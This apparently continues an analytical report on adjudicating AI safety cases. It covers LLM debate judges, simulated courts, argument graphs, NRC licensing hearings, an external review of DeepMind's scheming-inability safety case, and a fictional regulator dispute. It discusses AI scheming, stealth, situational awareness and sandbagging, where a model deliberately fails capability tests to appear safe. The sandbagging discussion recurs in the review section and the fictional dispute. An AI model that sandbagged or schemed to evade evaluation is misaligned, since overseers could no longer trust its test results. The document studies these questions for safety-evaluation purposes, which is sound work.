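| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The only statistically significant changes in the table were the gains for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the three small open models tested, and one of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

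The results with assigned beliefs are hard to interpret. The model was instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have found the debate unconvincing, or may have been following the first part of the instruction. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, it was right in 13% of runs before the debate and 8% after it.

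Panels of language models did worst when they had to agree. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a discussion that had to end in consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when two of the three judges had a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When no consensus was required, a judge who was the only one right changed its answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was the only one wrong.

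Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models got slightly worse. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the result. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

Developers have since released stronger models than these judges, and the pattern in the table gives no simple way to predict how the new ones would do. A stronger judge may recognize more bad arguments, but it may also face a stronger debater.

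### Simulated courts

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SimCourt, which simulates whole Chinese criminal trials. Copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and court clerk, and can look up laws and similar cases. They go through the trial's five stages, and the judge then passes sentence.

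In 200 real cases, the simulated judge agreed with the actual court on whether to grant probation 73% of the time with the simulated hearing and 50.5% without it. The hearing also raised agreement on whether to impose a fine from 68% to 83.5%, but the share of prison terms in the right statutory range rose only from 87% to 88%. These figures measure agreement with the sentences courts passed, so they can't show whether the hearing would help a judge recognise an innocent defendant.

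Three legal experts also compared 20 simulated hearings with records of the real trials, without being told which was which. They preferred the simulated judge overall in 19 of the 20 cases. The simulated judge was weakest at keeping cross-examination within the law, where the experts preferred it in 11 cases and the human judge in 3, with no clear preference in the other 6.

In one drug case, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions, and the simulated judge closed the evidence stage without ruling on the evidence. The human judge had the defendant check his signed statement and then formally accepted the evidence. In terms of Prakken's game, the simulated judge failed to use the powers that only an adjudicator has. An expert comparing two transcripts may give more weight to clear questions and full citations than to a judge's failure to object. DeepSeek has since released newer models,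 which may not have this weakness.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on 100 Chinese civil cases. Their main version used Kimi-K2.5 as judge and Qwen3.5-27B for both parties. Kimi-K2.5 also scored each simulated judgment against the real one, giving most weight to the outcome, the amounts and who was liable. Holding the hearing raised the average score only from 5.11 to 5.19. The gain was larger with a DeepSeek model as judge (4.68 to 5.03) and with a GLM model as judge (4.98 to 5.31).

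They then changed one condition at a time in 30 of the cases:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |
| Public opinion puts pressure on the judge | 5.14 |
| Judge told to close cases efficiently | 4.89 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 |
| Real court's findings of fact withheld | 4.95 |

The order of the evidence should not affect a judgment, so the lower score in that row is concerning. But the scores are averages over 30 cases, the same model acted as both judge and scorer, and small differences may be noise.

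Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger plaintiff helps because clearer claims give the judge a better structure to work with. Alternatively, the plaintiffs may have won most of the real cases. Anything that helped plaintiffs would then bring the simulated judgments closer to the real ones, even if it made the judge less fair.

The last row of the table shows a more basic limit. In the normal version, the simulated judge receives the facts as the real court found them, so the court has already resolved most of the conflicts in the evidence. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well the simulated judge would resolve them itself.

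### Language models and argument graphs

Prakken's logic requires someone to identify which arguments attack which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models can do this implicitly. They removed the links between arguments from existing maps of 22 debates, including three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, and asked models to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with those from a formula in which supporting arguments raise an argument's score and attacking arguments lower it, with stronger arguments having more effect.

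The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, which are now several generations old. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with the formula, and 0 means no agreement. On short debates from an online encyclopedia of arguments, the average correlation was 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 when the models saw worked examples and reasoned step by step. On the play, the best average was 0.35, and the models did worse on the two long acts than on the short one. When the experimenters shuffled the arguments without changing the links between them, Llama's agreement with the formula generally fell.

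A model can judge well and still have a low correlation, because the formula gave every argument the same starting score, 0.5, regardless of its content. For example, ranking an obviously false argument last would lower a model's correlation if nobody in the debate had attacked that argument.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, let the formula make the decision instead. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read a debate, wrote arguments for and against a proposed outcome from each speaker's point of view, and estimated how strong they were. A separate model, Perplexity Decider, gave the outcome a starting score *b* between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, with one supporting argument of strength *s* and one attacking argument of strength *a*, the final score is

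*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* is at least *a*, and *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) otherwise.

The system predicts the outcome if the final score is at least 0.5. For example, with *s* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.2, a starting score of 0.5 rises to 0.7, so the system predicts the outcome. If the starting score is 0.1, the same arguments raise it only to 0.46, so the system predicts the opposite.

On 2,186 questions from six collections of debates, this method was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for Perplexity Decider alone and 74.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. That is about 31 more correct answers than Perplexity Decider gave. When Han and colleagues replaced the starting score with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.7%, so the arguments improved on Perplexity Decider's guess but could not replace it. When Perplexity Decider was already at least 80% confident, using the arguments corrected 25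 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

Applying the formula mechanically did improve the method's accuracy. When a language model received the same arguments, links and scores and made the decision itself, accuracy was only 75.1%. This fits the finding of Sanayei and colleagues that models follow the structure of a debate imperfectly.

In this test, though, "right" meant matching the recorded outcome, such as which side gained more support from an audience, whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court, or whether Wikipedia's editors kept an article. A method was therefore scored as right even when it matched an audience's mistake.

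Han and colleagues ran a second test on factual claims. The system collected evidence from the web, let more credible items defeat less credible ones that contradicted them, and used Dung's procedure to find which items survived. A language model then saw all the evidence and gave an answer. On one collection of claims with conflicting sources, the model was right 78.2% of the time when it saw only the evidence. It was right 76.7% of the time when it also saw which items had survived, 78.5% when it instead saw the credibility scores, and 80.3% when it saw both. Knowing which items had survived therefore helped in this test only when the model also saw the credibility scores.

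Unlike Prakken's logic, that system lets two contradictory items both survive if they are equally credible, because neither then attacks the other.

### What happens to burdens, standards and admissibility

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here compares burdens of proof, standards of proof or rules of admissibility. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues asked their judges to choose between two answers, and neither side had to prove its case. Chen and colleagues varied the judge's patience but not who had to prove what. Han and colleagues came closest by varying the starting score, since a low one works like a presumption against a claim. But they did this to improve predictions, and they kept the threshold at 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 counted in favour of the claim, whereas a claimant with the burden of persuasion would lose a tie.

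This omission matters because a standard of proof changes which mistakes a decider makes as well as how many. The confidence ratings in Carro and colleagues' experiments roughly illustrate this. Among the human judges whose answers they pooled for this analysis, 61.3% were right after the debate. Of all the judges in the pool, 27.6% were at least 85% confident, and three quarters of those confident judges were right.

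Suppose that judges like these decide 2,000 disputes and the claimant deserves to win half of them. Suppose also that their confident answers favour each side equally often and are equally accurate for both. The table compares a rule under which the claimant wins whenever the judge believes the claim with one that also requires 85% confidence:

| The claimant wins if the judge | Undeserved wins | Undeserved losses | All mistakes |
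|---|---|---|---|
| believes the claim | 387 | 387 | 774 |
| believes it with at least 85% confidence | 69 | 793 | 862 |

The stricter rule produces more mistakes but far fewer undeserved wins. It is the better rule if an undeserved win does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an undeserved loss. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy would make the stricter rule look worse.

This calculation assumes that judges would report the same confidence if they knew that a case depended on it, but a judge who wants the claimant to win could say 85% instead of 70%. Testing this assumption would require giving the same debates to different judges with different instructions about the standard.

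The debate experiments also do not test Shin's argument that the burden of proof belongs on the party that usually has the evidence. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the two sides were equally well informed, so the judge had no reason to find one side's silence more suspicious than the other's. A test would have to give one side evidence that the other lacks and let that side choose what to show.

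To test rules of admissibility, researchers could repeat the detective experiment with an adjudicator who strikes out fallacies and asks the debaters to restate jargon in plain words before the judge reads the debate. If the 8.6-point shift disappeared, that would support giving the adjudicator this power. The test needs cases with known culprits rather than court verdicts, because real courts apply their own burdens of proof and rules for excluding evidence. A simulated court that used different ones might agree with real courts less often even if it reached the truth more often.

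## Disputes over safety cases in practice

Practical procedures for disputing a safety case need rules on matters these experiments left out, such as who must produce evidence and which objections deserve a hearing. American nuclear licensing has detailed rules on both, and judges who apply them. Outside reviewers have begun to challenge AI developers' safety cases, but nobody rules on their objections.

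### How to challenge a reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. A company that wants to build a reactor, or to run an old one longer, files an application explaining why the plant will be safe, and the agency's technical staff review it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "any person whose interest may be affected" can ask for a hearing. Challengers are typically states, towns, environmental groups and neighbours. To have *standing*, they must show that the licence could harm them. For a new reactor, living within about 50 miles is normally enough.

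A licensing board of three judges, typically one lawyer and two technical experts, usually hears the challenge. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to revise the hearing rules, the NRC says it prefers boards because they are independent, have both legal and technical expertise, and can concentrate on disputes.

An objection to an application is called a *contention*. To get one admitted, the challenger has to do four things:

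- state a specific issue of law or fact and explain the basis for raising it;
- show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding and matters to a finding the NRC has to make;
- offer facts or expert opinion in support;
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant by identifying what is wrong with the application or missing from it.

A challenger who wrote "the plant could flood" would fail this test, but one who wrote "the flood analysis relies on a levee that the county's engineers consider unsound" and attached the engineers' report might pass.

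The applicant has the burden of proof, normally by a preponderance of the evidence, so the challenger does not have to prove the contention at this stage or later. The burdens of production and persuasion are split in the same way as for self-defence in a murder trial. Challengers have an easier task in Prakken's game, where a party can put the other side behind just by asking "why?", than before a licensing board, which would reject a bare question.

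Some contentions concern an *omission*, such as a required analysis that the application lacks, and others concern the *adequacy* of an analysis that it contains. An applicant can resolve a contention of omission by supplying the missing analysis. A challenger who thinks the new analysis is poor has to file another contention. After the initial deadline, this requires good cause, which usually means new and materially different information.

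The NRC's staff also take part in the hearing, in a role that has no equivalent in Prakken's game. They can take a position on each contention and present witnesses, but they do not decide. Often they have concluded before the hearing that the application is acceptable. When they have, the challenger faces both the applicant and a public body with its own experts.

The losing party can ask the Commission, whose members head the agency, to review the board's decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court. A board's decision takes effect immediately by default, so the NRC may issue a licence while an appeal is pending. The courts also review how the agency handles issues common to many plants. *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026) reports that an appeals court let the agency rely on a generic environmental analysis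 when it renews licences. A challenger will find it hard to reopen an issue at one plant if the agency has already settled it for all of them.

### One contention from filing to ruling

In 1997 Private Fuel Storage, a company formed by several utilities, applied to store used reactor fuel in casks in Skull Valley, Utah. That November the state of Utah filed a contention that the company had not properly considered accidents, including military aircraft crashing into the site. F-16 fighter jets flew through the valley thousands of times a year. The board hearing the dispute admitted the contention in 1998.

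The company did not have to design for a crash if the yearly probability of one was below one in a million. Its estimate met this standard, largely because the company assumed that most pilots in trouble would steer away from the casks before ejecting. The NRC's staff accepted the estimate, but in March 2003 the board rejected it. The judges found the assumption unproven, and without it the probability was more than four in a million.

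Because the company had the burden of proof, Utah only had to give the board enough reason to doubt that pilots would steer away, not prove that they wouldn't. The board also disagreed with the agency's own experts, which would have been very unlikely if those experts had decided the case.

The company then argued instead that a crash was unlikely to break open a cask. The board held further hearings, which it closed to the public for security reasons, and accepted this argument by two votes to one in February 2005. The Commission upheld the decision that September. The NRC issued the licence in 2006, but nobody built the store.

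More than seven years passed between the contention and the board's last ruling on it. The company used some of that time to develop a better argument, which defended the casks instead of relying on the pilots. No one can check whether the final ruling was right. Even if the store had opened, decades without a crash would be weak evidence that the probability of one was as low as one in a million a year.

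### What changed after the order of May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to streamline its hearings and set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping existing ones running. The agency completed the resulting rule in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The rule took effect on December 3 and applies to hearing opportunities that open on or after that date, so older disputes continue under the old rules.

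The rule sorts disputes into three tracks. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an article for investors, gives the time limits:

| Track | Typical application | Time to request a hearing | Time for the board to decide admitted contentions | Target for completing the hearing, counted from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | new reactor without an approved design | 60 days | 135 days | 262 days |
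| Focused | most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 110 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | certain small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | – | 147 to 162 days |

Boards can extend their deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances. The NRC complained in its proposal that extensions had become routine. In 2018, for example, it had allowed extra time in a case about the Turkey Point plant for the kind of ordinary reasons it now wanted to exclude, such as the complexity of an application or a party's other litigation.

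Starting hearings earlier saves the most time. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their review, but now they begin as soon as the board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party wants to have the contention dismissed first. This saves months, but a challenger may have to argue without the staff's completed findings, which can reveal weak points in an application.

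Challengers also get less help with documents. The staff no longer have to compile a file for the hearing, and parties generally do not have to disclose internal text and voice messages. Oral hearings are no longer the default. An applicant has reasons to withhold damaging evidence, and these changes remove some of the ways a challenger might find it.

Gayed points out that the rule does not change the requirements for standing, the bar for admitting contentions or the safety standards. The NRC also dropped several of its proposals after receiving 33 sets of comments. One would have required challengers to present more of their evidence in the first filing. Another would have required organisations to be represented by a lawyer. The NRC's reason was that representatives without legal training often misunderstood the procedure and made unclear claims.

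Applicants complain mostly about time and money. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), calls the old process formalistic, long and costly, and says it often dealt with issues that had little bearing on safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants the public to keep its right to raise concerns, but asks boards to apply the rules on standing and admissibility strictly to late contentions.

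Gayed reports the NRC's own figures on contested cases. The agency expects challengers to request hearings in 15 proceedings a year. It expects boards to grant the requests in about 60% of these and about a third to reach a hearing on the evidence. Applicants, challengers and the agency together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases, or about $4 million for each of the 15 proceedings. The new rule should reduce the total to $46.5 million.

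When the NRC made its hearings less formal in 2004 to save time, Citizens Awareness Network and other groups sued because the new rules limited their rights to demand evidence before a hearing and to cross-examine witnesses. A federal appeals court upheld the rules. The NRC's estimates for the 2026 rule cover money and hours, but not whether boards will make more mistakes when they have less time.

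The NRC has also recently changed checks that do not depend on a challenger. It must hold hearings on some applications even when nobody objects, and its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for these hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes another rule that focuses an independent committee of reactor experts on novel and safety-significant issues. If these checks catch fewer problems, more will depend on challengers, who now have less time.

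The executive order also directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. A decider who weighs these benefits may accept a doubt about safety that a decider concerned only with safety would not. This matters most at the Commission, which both carries out the order and hears appeals from the boards.

### Reviewing an AI safety case without a judge

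No licensing board hears disputes about AI models. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about the risk of its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of that safety case.

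DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness* (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it). It adds that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities at the required level. A challenger must therefore show that a model could do severe harm without one of them, or that the tests do not establish that either is missing.

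Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what the company had published.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that aims for a case in which no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that they would not all follow the first person to speak. They then examined its scope and worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm. Two of them searched every element of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work.

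The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. This made them good adversaries, but it also means someone else would have to judge whether their objections succeed.

### What the reviewers found

Many of the reviewers' objections concern things DeepMind left undefined. The company did not specify how much harm counts as severe, and had written elsewhere that society should decide this. The reviewers therefore had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. It was also unclear whether the safety case covered only the model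 or also the tools and memory it might have in use.

A more basic question was whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or it was exploratory research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, the reviewers expected more in places than DeepMind set out to provide, such as when they criticized the lack of a risk analysis.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated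 $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

Only the first example, the CrowdStrike outage, exceeds the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. It refutes DeepMind's premise as worded, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm, since nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to evade controls. But controls that miss an honest mistake may also miss a deliberate one, so the narrower premise would still need evidence, and the reviewers found that DeepMind had offered little beyond the analogy with employees.

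One analysis weighed the results of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro by how much more likely they would be if a claim were true than if it were false. It found moderate support for narrow claims, such as that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use.

Failing a test for a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability if a capable model might deliberately hold back, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the ability is missing to 95%. If a model with the ability would sandbag and so fail half the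 time, a failure raises that probability only to about 66%.

Barrett and colleagues did not publish such numbers because their estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did the exercise found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that the results were not directly useful.

The safety case also lacked an account of when it would stop being valid. The model is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain abilities. One of these is situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the argument.

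### Three counter-cases

A list of separate defeaters does not show how much they matter together. The reviewers therefore also wrote *counter-cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

In their first counter-case, the reviewers argue that DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. More broadly, they argue that watching how a model behaves in particular tasks can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision.

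The second counter-case is an argument against relying on human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and may all make the same mistake at once. The people who check them get tired, work under time pressure and come to trust the systems. DeepMind had raised some of these doubts about its own case, but had not explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

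In the third, the reviewers argue that tests of a product can never justify such a decision without evidence about the organisation that makes it and how it works. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both kinds of evidence. Better tests could answer the other two objections but not this one. This objection also depends on the policy question of whether AI developers should meet the same requirements as those industries.

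A licensing board could settle that question by citing a regulation. It could also have ordered DeepMind to define severe harm before anyone spent months on the rest. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing what DeepMind had not published.

They say they would have preferred a *dialectic*, in which reviewers raise doubts, the developer answers or changes the safety case, and the reviewers respond to the new version. This is a good way to find defeaters, because an answer often rests on a premise that nobody has examined yet. For example, if DeepMind replied that it monitors its models more closely than CrowdStrike checked its updates, the reviewers could ask for evidence about the monitoring.

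The four person-months covered only the first round. Under the rules of Prakken's game, an unanswered attack succeeds, so DeepMind would be losing on every point the reviewers raised. But this could be only because the exchange stopped after the reviewers' turn, and nothing required DeepMind to reply.

### Access and independence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It published one review in October 2025 and another, about Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest work to their own, and say a main difference is that they had less contact with the developer than METR did.

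In the first review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, although it disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic published the review next to its report on its own website, so readers can compare the two, but nobody had to decide whether the disputed parts mattered. A reviewer's agreement also supports a conclusion less strongly if the reviewer rejects some of the reasons for it and has to rely on a general judgement instead.

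Closer contact with a developer gives a reviewer more information, but a reviewer who needs the developer's permission also has a reason to stay on good terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues call for third-party audits based on deep, secure access to developers' unpublished information. They propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

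Barrett and colleagues propose, more modestly, that a developer with confidential evidence should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers, with more access for more dangerous systems. They also worry that published criticism could discourage developers from releasing safety cases. A reactor company does not have that option, because it cannot get a licence without filing an application that others can challenge.

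The two procedures divide an adjudicator's work as follows:

| Task | Reactor licensing | Review of DeepMind's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who may object | the board, under the rules on standing | nobody; anyone can object to what the developer publishes |
| Screen objections | the board | the reviewers choose their own |
| Assign the burden of proof | regulations put it on the applicant | the reviewers treat it as the developer's |
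| Set the standard for safety | regulations and the Commission | the reviewers, for lack of a clear one |
| Make parties disclose evidence | the board enforces disclosure rules | nobody |
| End the argument | the board, under deadlines | it ended with the project |
| Decide and give reasons | the board, subject to appeal | nobody |

At present, the developer of an AI model usually decides whether to deploy it, even though the developer is also one of the parties. Businesses that build on these models face a similar decision with less information. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company could use the developer's safety case in its own argument for safety, but the researchers found that developers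 do not currently share their safety cases with customers.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a short argument that they understand a safety case well enough to decide on it. The decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the case, reason about it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it, and they would have to list what they do not understand. Reviewers could question this argument even where no judge is available. The researchers have devised tests of such understanding but have not yet tried them.

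## A safety case and its challengers taken through the model

An AI regulator with the powers of a reactor licensing board could hear a dispute over a safety case much as the judge hears the contract dispute in Prakken's game. In the illustration below, the opening arguments loosely follow the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, but the developer's replies, the challenger's evidence about the tests and the regulator's rulings are fictional.

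### The dispute

A developer wants to deploy an AI model that will write and change software for large companies. The developer argues that such a model could cause severe harm only if it were exceptionally good at *stealth*, the ability to act unnoticed, and that this model failed tests of stealth. The challenger replies that severe harm doesn't require stealth, since a faulty software update once crashed millions of computers although nobody was hiding anything, and that the model may have failed the tests on purpose.

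In the table, Dev is the developer, Ch the challenger and Reg the regulator. The last three columns show who is ahead on each of the developer's two premises and overall. The table omits passes.

| No. | Move | Answers | Harm takes stealth | Model lacks stealth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dev: The model is safe to deploy. | – | – | – | Dev |
| 2 | Ch: Why? | 1 | – | – | Ch |
| 3 | Dev: Severe harm takes exceptional stealth, and the model lacks it. | 2 | – | – | Dev |
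| 4 | Ch: Harm does not take stealth. A faulty update crashed millions of computers. | 3 | Ch | – | Ch |
| 5 | Dev: Two engineers must approve every change this model makes, so that example does not apply. | 4 | Dev | – | Dev |
| 6 | Ch: Why does the model lack stealth? | 3 | Dev | Ch | Ch |
| 7 | Dev: It failed our tests of stealth. | 6 | Dev | Dev | Dev |
| 8 | Ch: The tests understate its ability, because it held back. | 7 | Dev | Ch | Ch |
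| 9 | Dev: Why do you think it held back? | 8 | Dev | Dev | Dev |
| 10 | Ch: Why do you think it did not? | 9 | Dev | Ch | Ch |
| 11 | Reg: The challenger must produce evidence that it did. | 10 | Dev | Dev | Dev |
| 12 | Ch: In several transcripts, it wrote that this was probably a test. | 9 | Dev | Ch | Ch |
| 13 | Dev: We trained it to do well on similar tasks, and its scores did not rise. | 12 | Dev | Dev | Dev |
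| 14 | Dev: A confidential study of its internal workings shows that it was trying. | 12 | Dev | Dev | Dev |
| 15 | Reg: The study is inadmissible. | 14 | Dev | Dev | Dev |

The questions at moves 9 and 10 oppose each other, so the regulator has to decide which side must produce evidence. It requires the challenger to do so, because anyone can suspect any model of holding back, and no test would be worth running if suspicion alone could defeat it. The opposite ruling would not have changed the result here, since both sides have evidence, but it would have mattered if the challenger had found nothing in the transcripts.

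At move 14 the developer offers a study that it refuses to show to the challenger's experts, even if they promise to keep it secret, and the regulator excludes it. It might be better to let experts whom both sides trust read the study, but the game leaves no time for this because the regulator has to rule on each move right after the party's turn. The game would need a way to suspend a piece of evidence until someone has checked it.

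### Balanced evidence on the tests

Suppose the regulator finds the transcripts and the training experiment equally convincing. The transcripts show that the model suspected it was being tested, but not that this suspicion made it perform worse. In the experiment, extra training revealed no hidden ability, but a model that was deliberately holding back might have resisted the training too.

The challenger moves next, and its only evidence is the transcripts. It may use them again, this time against the training experiment, unless it has the burden of persuasion on this issue, because the game bars only the party with that burden from repeating an argument.

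- **The developer has to show that the model did not hold back.** The challenger repeats its argument from the transcripts. The developer may not repeat the experiment in reply and has nothing else. The tests no longer support its claim, and the regulator refuses deployment.
- **The challenger has to show that the model held back.** The challenger may not repeat its argument. The experiment stands unanswered, the developer stays ahead, and the regulator allows deployment.

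The model, the tests and the regulator's view of the evidence are the same in both cases. If the regulator had admitted the excluded study and found it stronger than the transcripts, the developer would have won regardless of who had the burden of proof.

The example also shows a timing problem in the game. Prakken has the judge settle the burdens of persuasion after the argumentation phase, but the ban on repetition depends on them while the parties are still arguing. In his own example, he avoids the problem by assuming from the start that the plaintiff has every burden. A regulator who wants to divide the burdens has to announce the division before the argument begins.

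The challenger never questioned the developer's other premise, the rule that two engineers must approve every change, so a silent regulator accepts it. But busy engineers may approve changes they have barely read. If the regulator raises this in the decision phase and finds that the rule gives little protection, the counterexample succeeds and the developer loses under either allocation, without a chance to show how carefully its engineers check.

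### Raising the standard of proof

Suppose next that the evidence about the tests is not balanced, and the regulator gives one weight to the evidence that the model did its best and another to the evidence that it held back. Under the preponderance standard, the party with the burden needs only the greater weight. The clear and convincing standard here requires a weight above 0.6 and a lead of more than 0.4, as in the earlier example about signatures. The table assumes that the developer wins on everything else.

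| Did its best / held back | Developer has burden, preponderance | Developer has burden, clear and convincing | Challenger has burden, preponderance | Challenger has burden, clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.3 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 0.7 / 0.5 | allow | refuse | allow | allow |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | refuse | refuse | allow | allow |
| 0.5 / 0.7 | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow |
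| 0.3 / 0.9 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The higher standard changes the second row from approval to refusal if the developer has the burden, but it changes the fourth row from refusal to approval if the challenger has it, even though the evidence in that row suggests that the model held back. Demanding "strong evidence" is therefore cautious only if the demand applies to the party arguing for safety.

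The developer's argument also depends on both premises, so a regulator that applies a standard to each separately should check whether the conclusion is still certain enough.

The standard of proof is different from the level of safety that the developer has to prove. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, a chance of catastrophe below one in ten million a year, sets a level of safety. A regulator could require that level and accept a preponderance of the evidence for it, or require a lower level and insist on near certainty. If a rule fixes only one of the two, the regulator can still make the overall test strict or lenient by adjusting the other.

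### What a regulator should fix and explain

The change from refusal to approval is a good reason to assign the burden of persuasion and the standard separately for each issue, before anyone knows how the evidence will turn out. A regulator that waits can choose the allocation that gives the result it prefers, and an outsider would have trouble telling that it had done so.

Some recent government decisions did not meet this requirement. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) describes a June 12 order that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model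 from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise but objects that the government used export-control powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules. The first is the lack of definitions of harm and acceptable risk. The committee thinks the government should decide what risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for that decision. On this view, a regulator hearing a single case should apply a level of safety that the government has already set.

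The regulator should also give reasons when it excludes evidence. In the example, "inadmissible" could mean that the study came too late, that nobody could check it or that it was irrelevant. If nobody could check it, the developer can offer access next time, but that won't help if the study was late. The challenger also needs to know the reason, since it might be willing to accept a summary.

Before deciding, the regulator should go through the tree and answer every attack that still stands against the side it means to favour. Suppose the developer has the burden of persuasion, the challenger has repeated its argument from the transcripts, and the regulator privately finds the training experiment more convincing. If the regulator approves the model without adding a priority argument for why the experiment outweighs the transcripts, its decision contradicts the tree. It does not have to discuss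 the challenger's attacks that have already failed.

To answer attacks, the developer must state the steps of its argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety-case template in which evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. A challenger could not undercut the step from "the system failed the tests" to "the system lacks the ability", because the template never states it.

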